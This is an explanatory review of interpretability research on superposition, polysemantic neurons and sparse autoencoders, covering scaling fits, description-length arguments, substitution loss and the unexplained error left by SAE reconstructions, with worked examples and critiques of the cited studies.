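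The critical width has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit, which is a little surprising for a network that reads its features in a single step. But full representation is a much weaker condition than the exact recovery that basis pursuit achieves. At the critical width, reading a stored feature produces about as much error as ignoring it. Accurate values require a considerably wider network.

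When some features are more frequent than others, networks store the rare ones last and must be wider to represent them all. The loss is still lower, because the frequent features get more room and less interference. These results come from mostly independent features whose frequencies differ only moderately, and real features surely fit those conditions less well. Guo and colleagues point to one sign of a similar threshold in practice. In another team's experiments, small models trained to imitate a language model stopped improving at a certain loss when their width was below a critical value of the same form.

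### Does superposition explain why larger models are better?

A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference is an important reason. They trained toy models with up to 10,240 features of varying frequency and used a training setting to control how many features each model stored.

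When the models stored few features, the loss was roughly the total frequency of the features they dropped, so how fast it fell with width depended on how quickly the frequencies tailed off. When the models stored all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for several very different distributions of frequency. This is because the squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is 1/m on average, so doubling the width halves the typical squared interference. The exception was data where a few features were far more common than the rest, for which the loss fell even faster.

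To compare this with real language models, the researchers treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the row of the model's last matrix that turns the final activations into a score for that token. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with the formula

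loss = C/mᵃ + constant

where the constant covers whatever the size of the model can't change, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The best exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then remove about 47% of the reducible loss, close to the 50% that an exact 1/m law implies. Chinchilla, a well-known set of scaling measurements from DeepMind, gives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

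These numbers fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Almost any large set of well-spread directions has squared overlaps of about 1/m, so finding this in a language model doesn't establish that the overlaps cause the loss. The wider models also have more layers and parameters, which could lower the loss for other reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model leaves out the layers that process the text. They argue that the loss from those layers probably falls at a similar rate, because developers tend to balance width and depth, but they have no formula for it. Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support a connection between superposition and how loss scales, but caution that the mechanism has not been established. Changing a language model's overlaps without changing its size would be a better test of whether they cause the loss.

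### Neurons with one main job

The idea of superposition became popular partly because it could explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

Neurons can respond to several features even without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although the features don't interfere with each other. Neurons can also end up with several features by chance, because of their starting values, even in a network that has room for all the features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions and by how well a decoder can recover the features,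 without reference to what single neurons do.

Neurons in language models now seem much less polysemantic than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

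The new figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew an offshoot, though someone who saw only the end result might call it two unrelated jobs.

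The essay also gives a different account of what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an image model, InceptionV1, over a 300-fold range of sizes, with changes to the architecture that help its deep layers learn. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds. The toy model could hardly have found this solution, because its features are independent and its loss function measures the error on each one separately, so it has no similar features to merge. In real data, confusing two kinds of car is usually a less serious error than confusing a car with a cat, and a good lossy code would take advantage of that.

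A more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much a model depends on its weaker activations. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these groups' activations to zero at every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though they describe some as genuinely polysemantic.

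That experiment used one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group writing as inneratom-ai, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A description of how the largest model handles even one token could therefore be very long, even if each part were easy to understand. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, which would require labelling what the neurons do.

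Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but not if judged by what it contributes to the output.

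This result can't be compared directly with Cammarata's either, because one is a share of cases and the other a share of poles. But both make it hard to argue that language models routinely pack arbitrary mixtures of concepts into single neurons.

These results don't rule out superposition, for two reasons. The first is the decision to count poles. A neuron that responds to one concept when positive and to an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles, even though it stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension, as in the smallest toy model. The 90% figure alone doesn't show how often this happens.

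The second reason is that features can overlap in the residual stream even if each neuron represents only one feature. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all add their vectors to a stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so those vectors can't all be perpendicular. Some of them may express the same concept, but if they represent more distinct concepts than the stream has dimensions, those concepts must overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this compression in the residual stream, where space is most limited. Linsefors doesn't expect it among the MLP neurons, which are the ones these studies examined, because overlap in both places would cause too much interference.

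Overlap in the residual stream would make a network hard to interpret even for someone with a perfect list of its features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this person would still find misleading connections between features. An earlier feature writes to the stream along one direction, and a later feature reads from it along another. If the two directions overlap, the model's weights connect the two features, even if they are never active in the same text and the connection does nothing useful. To tell these accidental connections from real mechanisms, a researcher has to run the model on real text and measure what each connection does.

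## Sparse autoencoders as short descriptions of activations

Given a network's feature directions, a decoder can often identify which features are active, even when the directions overlap. In a language model, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large set of candidate directions from the activations, then rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoders in the section on PCA compress a vector by using fewer numbers, whereas an SAE uses many more numbers than its input has but sets nearly all of them to zero.

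### Encoder, dictionary and loss

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the standard design, which turns an activation vector x into a code z and then into a reconstruction x′:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂z + b₂

For each coordinate of z, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. It then applies σ, often a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space and an entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry by its coordinate in z and adds up the results. An entry is active for an input if its coordinate isn't zero. Researchers often call the entries features, but an entry is only a guess at a feature the network represents.

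In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty for activity. A larger λ makes the code sparser but increases the error. The entries must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making the coordinates of z tiny and the entries very long.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate coordinates. If an activation vector equals one entry and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when that entry's coordinate is 0.9, because raising it to 1 would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest coordinates and setting the rest to zero. A common variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active entries, so complicated inputs can use more.

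The SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), for example, encode a layer of Qwen3.5-9B with 4,096 activations. They have 65,536 dictionary entries, with a budget of 128 active entries, and were trained on a billion tokens of text.

### More coordinates, fewer bits

The code in that example is compressed even though it has 16 times as many coordinates as the vector it describes. Most of the code's coordinates are zero, and a long row of zeros takes very little space to describe.

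If a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the decoder, the sender can transmit only the position and value of each active dictionary entry for each token. A position takes 16 bits, since the dictionary has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 entries. If each value takes 7 bits, 128 active entries take 128 × (16 + 7) = 2,944 bits. Sending all 4,096 activations at 7 bits each would take 28,672 bits, almost ten times as many.

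PCA with 128 components would also send 128 numbers, but it wouldn't need to send positions because it uses the same 128 directions for every token. The extra bits for positions let the SAE use a different set of directions for each token.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used this picture to treat SAEs as lossy codes. With L₀ active entries on average, B bits per value and D entries in the dictionary, the description takes up to about

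L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of about 25,000 entries active, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. Allowing that error could account for the whole saving. By the rate-distortion formula in the first section, reducing the error of a normally distributed coordinate to 7% of its variance takes ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits, and no other distribution with the same variance needs more. 768 coordinates therefore need at most 1,473 bits, almost the same as the SAE. The best code could be shorter still, because the coordinates are related to each other. The SAE's description could also be shortened, since the formula for its length ignores that some entries are more common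 than others.

The better argument for the SAE is that a person can interpret its description piece by piece. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of a whole code should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its active entries. An efficient code for the raw activations would normally lack this property, just as the individual bytes of a compressed file mean nothing on their own.

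### Charging for a larger dictionary

Most researchers use the average number of active entries as the rate and the squared error as the distortion. This rate ignores the size of the dictionary, so an SAE can score well without finding any pattern. For example, if the dictionary had one entry for every possible text, exactly one entry would be active each time and the error would be zero.

The minimum description length principle avoids this by choosing the explanation that takes the fewest bits in total, including the bits needed to name each active entry. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts of 128 tokens. Naming one of them takes 1,999 bits, and 7 more bits for the value make 2,006, which is worse than the 1,405 bits of the ordinary SAE. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their own formula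 adds it.)

The full principle also counts the bits needed to describe the decoder. For a reasonable dictionary, these add little to the total. The Qwen dictionary has 268 million numbers, which take about 1.9 billion bits at 7 bits each, or only 1.9 bits per token when spread over a billion training tokens. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text would take impossibly many bits to describe.

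Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and compared their description lengths. Wide dictionaries with few active entries contained near copies of whole digits, while narrow dictionaries with many active entries contained small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

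Description length can also help to decide when an SAE has divided a concept too finely. Researchers have found that small SAEs had a single entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while larger SAEs had separate entries for its digits and letters. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the SAE's objective is enough to cause this splitting. As the dictionary grows, the best solution uses finer and finer categories, until each data point's direction has its own entry.

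Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, are each present in 20% of inputs. An SAE can give each concept its own entry, so that 0.4 entries are active on average. It can instead use three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, which lowers the average to 0.36. A penalty on activity therefore favours using three entries. But if the sender encodes each entry separately, the description gets longer, because recording which entries are active takes 1.51 bits per input with three entries and 1.44 with two.

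The result changes if A and B nearly always occur together. If 18% of inputs contain both, 2% contain only A, and 2% contain only B, two entries take 1.44 bits and three take 0.96, so giving the combination its own entry shortens the description.

### Naming groups of directions

A good description may need a larger unit than one direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups dictionary entries into blocks that become active together. If 16 of 4,096 three-entry blocks are active, naming them takes about 148 bits. Naming 48 active entries in an ordinary SAE with the same 12,288 entries takes about 449 bits, because any combination of entries can be active.

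The researchers tested this on DINOv3, a model that represents images. To decide how much error to allow, they first rounded the activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers still performed. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects hardly got worse until the error reached about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation got worse above about 10%. At both limits, blocks gave shorter descriptions than an ordinary SAE. At the 20% limit, the best size was two to four dimensions per block. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three on average.

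Some features, such as the angle of a curve, may need more than one direction. The image model InceptionV1 has neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. An SAE divides the angles into slices and gives each slice its own entry. Fel and colleagues found that a single block can represent all the angles as one closed loop, much like the circles seen with PCA in networks trained on modular addition. On this account, the SAE splits the angles into separate entries because it assumes that every feature is a single direction.

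### The price of purer entries

Neither the number of bits nor the squared error measures whether an entry stands for one concept. An entry that stands for both French text and cooking recipes may be very efficient. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) therefore adds polysemanticity, the mixing of concepts in one entry, as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion.

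Their definition assumes that somebody knows the true direction of every concept. For each of the m dictionary entries, it finds the concept with the most similar direction:

P = average over the entries of (1 − highest squared cosine similarity with any concept)

An entry that points exactly along a concept contributes 0 to P, and a dictionary with P = 0 is monosemantic. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine similarity of ½ with each, so it contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of ten contributes 0.9.

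Mencattini and colleagues prove that a stricter limit on P can never reduce the minimum rate for a given distortion, or the minimum distortion for a given rate. A stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't be better than the best of the larger one. The same argument would work for any extra requirement, so it doesn't show how much requiring purity raises the rate or distortion, if at all.

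To calculate the cost, they use a simple model. Each concept is either present or absent, the concepts' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of those present. For a monosemantic SAE that never reports an absent concept, they show that

D + R = expected number of concepts present

where D is the average squared error and R is the average number of active entries. Each concept that is present either has an active entry, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error.

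For example, suppose four concepts each have a probability of 0.2, so an input contains 0.8 of them on average. A monosemantic dictionary with three entries must omit one concept. That concept appears in a fifth of inputs, so D = 0.2, and the other three give R = 0.6. Omitting a second concept would make both D and R 0.4. If the concepts are independent and the SAE can use at most two entries at once, the three-entry dictionary must also leave out a concept whenever all three of its concepts are present, which gives D = 0.208 and R = 0.592. D + R is 0.8 in every case.

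### Why concepts that occur together get merged

A polysemantic SAE can do better than this identity allows. Suppose two concepts always occur together, in 20% of inputs. Two pure entries reconstruct them perfectly at a rate of 0.4, while one entry for their sum does so at a rate of 0.2. The SAE could not learn from the data that there are two concepts.

Merging two concepts into one dictionary entry can lower an SAE's reconstruction error even if the concepts sometimes occur apart. Suppose there are three concepts and only two dictionary entries, both of which can be active at once. A monosemantic SAE might represent the second and third concepts and drop the first. Another SAE might keep the entry for the third and merge the first two into an entry that becomes active only when both are present. The second SAE has a lower error when the first two concepts occur together, because it also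 reconstructs the first, but a higher error when the second occurs without the first. Merging therefore gives a lower error overall if the second concept occurs with the first more often than without it.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence causes merging, and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. Two independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs meet the condition, because each accompanies the other more than half the time even though they are uncorrelated. But a concept present in less than half of inputs, as sparse features are, can accompany another more than half the time only if the two are positively correlated. The distinction therefore matters little for sparse features in this example.

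How much purity raises the rate also depends on how we measure the rate. Mencattini and colleagues count active entries and ignore the bits needed to specify which ones are active. If two concepts always occur together, a code that exploits this needs no extra bits to report the second one, so two pure entries take no more bits than one merged entry. Part of the increase in the model therefore comes from counting active entries instead of bits.

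The model also leaves out how strongly a concept is present and the constants in the encoder and decoder, and it allows only entries that are plain sums of concept directions. It assumes that a monosemantic SAE encodes and decodes with the same directions, but Mencattini and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't affect the result. The most limiting assumption is that the concepts are perpendicular, which rules out superposition in the network. The calculations therefore describe how an SAE with too few entries can mix concepts that the network represents separately.

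An experiment with artificial data went beyond this assumption by using 20 concepts in six dimensions. Stricter limits on polysemanticity again raised the rate or the distortion. Real SAEs have far larger dictionaries, but a language model may still represent more concepts than the dictionary has entries.

### Testing measures of interpretability

Nobody can calculate P for a language model, because the true concepts are unknown. Researchers use substitute measures, and Mencattini and colleagues used their theorem to test nine of them. They took published scores from the SAEBench benchmark and compared pairs of SAEs in which one was lower on rate, distortion or both, and higher on neither. By their reasoning, that SAE should be the more polysemantic one. They counted how often each measure gave the opposite order, which would happen half the time by chance. Their introduction mentions SAEs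 for both Gemma and GPT-2, but they report results only for Gemma.

| Measure | What it tests | Opposite order, TopK SAEs | Opposite order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | whether a language model's description of an entry predicts when it is active | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | whether changing entries removes a chosen kind of knowledge | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | whether specific entries replace a general one in some cases | 48% | 77% |
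| Splitting | whether one concept is divided between entries | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | whether a few entries are enough to detect a known concept | 35% | 71% |

None of the nine measures came close to zero. AutoInterp, which Mencattini and colleagues describe as by far the most expensive, did worst. They take these results as evidence that the common measures don't track polysemanticity.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which is about the best SAE a given design can achieve, while the test compares individual SAEs. One SAE may beat another on both rate and distortion because it has a larger dictionary or better training, and the theorem allows it to be less polysemantic too. So even a perfect measure of polysemanticity could fail the test on some pairs. The 99% for AutoInterp may mean that, among these SAEs, the ones that reconstruct well with few entries also have entries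 that are easier to describe.

Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which the directions of some SAEs barely moved from their random starting values, yet these SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAEs to estimate how many features a layer represents. They add up each entry's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ, and the effective number of features is

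F = exp(H(p)) = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For example, four entries with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 3.6 effective features. The formula is the one used for the entropy-based effective dimension in the section on PCA, but with shares of activation instead of variance. PCA can't find more directions than there are neurons, but an SAE can have any number of entries. Bereska and colleagues therefore measure superposition as F/N, the number of effective features per neuron. If the four entries describe a layer of two neurons, F/N is 1.8.

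F is better understood as a measure of how widely the SAE spreads its activity. Their interpretation of F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference is too strong. The entropy gives the number of equally used entries that would have the same diversity, but it ignores whether the entries' directions overlap and whether the entries are ever active together.

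The measure does work well on networks whose features are known. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the kind described in the previous section, each with 20 features and five neurons. They estimated each model's superposition twice, first from its weights and then using only an SAE trained on its activations. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that SAEs can rank such models by superposition, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the counts themselves are right.

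They also applied the measure to several other networks:

- **Dropout** is a training method that switches off random neurons so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. It reduced the effective number of features by up to half. The researchers suggest that each feature had to spread over more neurons as a backup, which left room for fewer features.
- **Grokking** on the 53-number addition task brought a sharp drop in the count, just as the network began to answer new sums correctly. This matches the fall in effective dimension that Liu and colleagues saw, though the new result comes from a single training run.
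- **Sorting and reversing short sequences** produced no superposition. When the researchers forced these networks into fewer dimensions, F/N rose to about 1 and then stopped rising, and accuracy eventually collapsed. These tasks probably use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse enough to share dimensions.
- **Pythia-70M**, a small language model, had the most effective features in an early layer. The text of the paper gives 5,600 for that layer, or about 11 per neuron, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per neuron. The count fell in the middle layers and rose again before the end.

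Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to small changes in an image that are designed to fool them. If so, adversarial training, in which a network learns from images changed in this way, should reduce superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that it sometimes increases the number of effective features instead. In networks that had to distinguish only two classes of image, the number as much as doubled. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. The effect also depended on the network's size. Among simple networks with one hidden layer, the narrowest lost features whatever the task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a larger image model, early layers lost up to half of their features, and late layers gained up to four times as many.

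The researchers propose that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it keeps only its most reliable ones. This fits the main trends but not all the details. In some networks, moderate adversarial training increased the feature count, and stronger training reduced it below its starting point. The results do rule out the prediction that a more robust network always has a lower feature count.

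### Does the count describe the network or the SAE?

Suppose an SAE splits every entry into two, each with half the original activation. The entropy rises by ln 2, so F doubles, although the network hasn't changed. A count of effective features is therefore meaningful only if something limits this kind of splitting.

Bereska and colleagues tested this on a small network with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. As the dictionary grew, the count levelled off with λ at 0.1 or 1 but kept growing with λ at 0.01. With λ at 10, the SAE suppressed the features altogether. The levelling off is good evidence that the network limits the count to some extent, at least in this range. Dorrell's result suggests that the levelling off would eventually end, since the best solution for an extremely wide dictionary gives every direction in the data its own entry.

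The entries also vary between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M more than once, changing only the random seed. With about 32 active entries per token, one measure of agreement between the runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.82, where 1 means the dictionaries match. The type with the lowest agreement had the most accurate reconstructions, explaining 96% of the variance. This variation makes it harder to treat the entries behind the count as a list of the network's own features. It doesn't prove that the count is unstable, because two different dictionaries can still give the same F.

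A count from one kind of text may also not apply to another. Dorrell derived conditions that the entries of an optimal SAE must satisfy, and found that real SAEs meet them on their training data but fail increasingly as datasets become less similar to it.

Even an optimal SAE can give a misleading count of features if a feature isn't a single direction. For example, InceptionV1's loop of curve angles could reasonably count as one feature. If an SAE divided the loop into ten equally common slices, with an entry for each, the count would be about ten.

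Bereska and colleagues accept most of these problems and recommend using F only to compare networks, with the same SAE settings for each. This helps, but the same settings can have different effects on different networks. If adversarial training doubled the size of a network's activations, a penalty of λ = 0.1 would effectively be half as strong. In the dictionary test, a weak penalty let the count keep growing.

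## What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE never reconstructs a language model's activations exactly, and the squared error doesn't show whether the missing part affects the model's predictions. To test this, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every token, and then run the later layers as usual. The resulting rise in the model's loss is called the substitution loss.

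The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. An extra 0.1 nats raises the perplexity by about 11%.

### How large is the substitution loss?

Many papers convert the substitution loss into a score called loss recovered, which uses a model with that layer's activations set to zero as the baseline:

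loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million entries on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE scored 98.2%, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

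Both numbers can be right because zeroing the activations ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means that substituting the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18 nats. Loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so a difference of that size can correspond to a large difference in the computing power used for training. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with computing power. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power can still do much of what the larger one does, so this comparison doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

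More recent figures from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* give the substitution loss directly:

| Model | Normal loss (nats) | Substitution loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 27% |

To convert these losses into computing power, we would need a curve of loss against training for each family of models. The SAEs in this paper, which have about 14,000 to 16,000 entries by default for models of this size, are also far smaller than the one for GPT-4. The table therefore doesn't show whether SAEs have improved since 2024.

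A good average score on ordinary text can also hide failure at a particular task. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs on a model that takes both images and text. The SAEs' loss-recovered scores were similar to those of SAEs for language-only models, and replacing the activations at the image tokens with SAE reconstructions made the model only slightly worse at answering questions about pictures. When the researchers replaced the activations at every token, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They suspect that the multiple-choice questions differed too much from the image captions that made up most of the SAEs' training data.

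### Why explained variance can mislead

Deleting a thousandth of the variance in GPT-2's activations tripled its perplexity in the PCA experiment described earlier. SAEs can also lose important information while explaining nearly all of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component holds about 99.89% of the variance, so an SAE that reconstructs that component well will explain almost all of the variance even if it misses everything else. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

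The component is so large because of massive activations, a few extremely large values that help control where the model attends. Deleting them would damage the model, so the researchers subtracted the component, trained an SAE on the rest, and added the component back before the later layers ran. With the same number of active entries, this reduced the error outside the component by up to 34% and the substitution loss by up to 44%.

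The same component distorts judgments about which dictionary entries matter. Researchers often rank entries by how much the loss rises when they delete each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked entries had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. An SAE can build the large component from several entries that each point only partly along it, as long as their other parts cancel out. Deleting one of these entries upsets the cancellation and raises the loss, so the entry looks important even though another training run would use a different set. In the models with this problem, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries had a match once the researchers removed the component from the SAE's input.

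An SAE can also explain less variance than another and still raise the model's loss by less. Each layer of a transformer largely passes on what earlier layers computed. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted a linear map that predicts a later layer from an earlier one, and trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map couldn't predict. Reconstructing four layers of Pythia-1.4B this way explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but the model's loss was lower at every level of sparsity. The lowest loss with this method was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

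That comparison favours the new method, because it reconstructs the last layer using active entries from all four SAEs, while an ordinary SAE uses only its own. Each SAE also received activations from an undisturbed run of the model. When errors from one replaced layer could affect the next, ordinary SAEs did better with few active entries, and the new method did better with 160 or more.

### The unexplained remainder

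A larger dictionary reduces the error, but perhaps not to zero. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of SAEs of increasing size, the best fit levelled off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the remaining error in existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error x − x′ from the original activations x, then split the error into the part the map predicts and the part it doesn't.

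The split helps because a missing feature can leave a linear error. If all the features have perpendicular directions and the SAE has no entry for one of them, the error is that feature's direction multiplied by its value, which a linear map can calculate exactly from the activations. A larger dictionary might learn the feature and remove this error. An SAE that made every activation 10% too small would also produce a linear error, but the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activations. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so such shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

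The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict. When a small SAE reconstructed a token badly, a large one tended to as well.

As the dictionary grew, with the number of active entries held fixed, the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues focused on, though it fell somewhat in other layers. For example, if an SAE misses 30% of the variance, half of it linear and half nonlinear, a larger dictionary might reduce the linear part from 15% to 7% but leave the nonlinear part at 15%. Allowing more active entries did reduce the nonlinear part, but it made the description longer.

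The nonlinear part was also harder to describe. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and the entries it learned were slightly less interpretable. A more powerful method of choosing which entries to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

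Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the error contains few features that an SAE could still learn. This is plausible, but splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts isn't enough to establish it, because overlapping features can also leave a nonlinear error. In the smallest toy model of superposition, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is active in 10% of inputs and an SAE has an entry for only one of them, a linear map predicts 55% of the variance in the error. The other 45% would count as nonlinear, even though the SAE is missing only an ordinary feature.

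Training SAEs on a narrower kind of text can also reduce the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (August 2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than general-purpose ones, and the model's loss was closer to normal. Their entries included one for infectious mononucleosis, while the examples from a general-purpose SAE included one for the word "often".

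The medical SAEs left a smaller error than the general-purpose SAEs, and a linear map could predict less of it, as expected if they had learned medical features that the general-purpose SAEs lacked. But O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher value for the nonlinear part of the error. They define this part as a share of the activations' total variance, so it seems to have grown in absolute terms even though the total error shrank. That makes it hard to accept their conclusion that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

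### Which readouts survive compression?

Two SAEs with the same squared error can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) measures this with linear readouts, which predict a property of a text from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Deshpande refits each readout after compression and checks whether its predictions have changed.

For example, suppose two texts have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly, while another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one active entry per text. Suppose we then fit a readout to output 1 for the first text and 0 for the second, with a penalty of 0.5 on large weights. Fitted to the original activations, the readout outputs 0.5 for the first text. Fitted to the reconstructions, it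 outputs 0.69 with the first SAE and 0.5 with the second. If the readout should pick out the second text instead, its output for that text is 0.5 with the first SAE and 0.69 with the second.

Deshpande's method adds this kind of disagreement to the usual training objective:

α × reconstruction error + γ × disagreement between readouts

where α and γ set the weight of each term, and the SAE also has a limit on its active entries. If the rows of a matrix X are the activations for n texts and y lists the values the readout should give, the fitted readout's predictions are

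K y, where K = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

and λ is the penalty on large weights. The disagreement is the squared difference between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstruction, averaged over many random choices of y and divided by the average size of the original predictions. The reconstruction term is still necessary. Rotating all the activations would leave every refitted readout unchanged, but the later layers of the language model are not refitted and would receive inputs they can't use.

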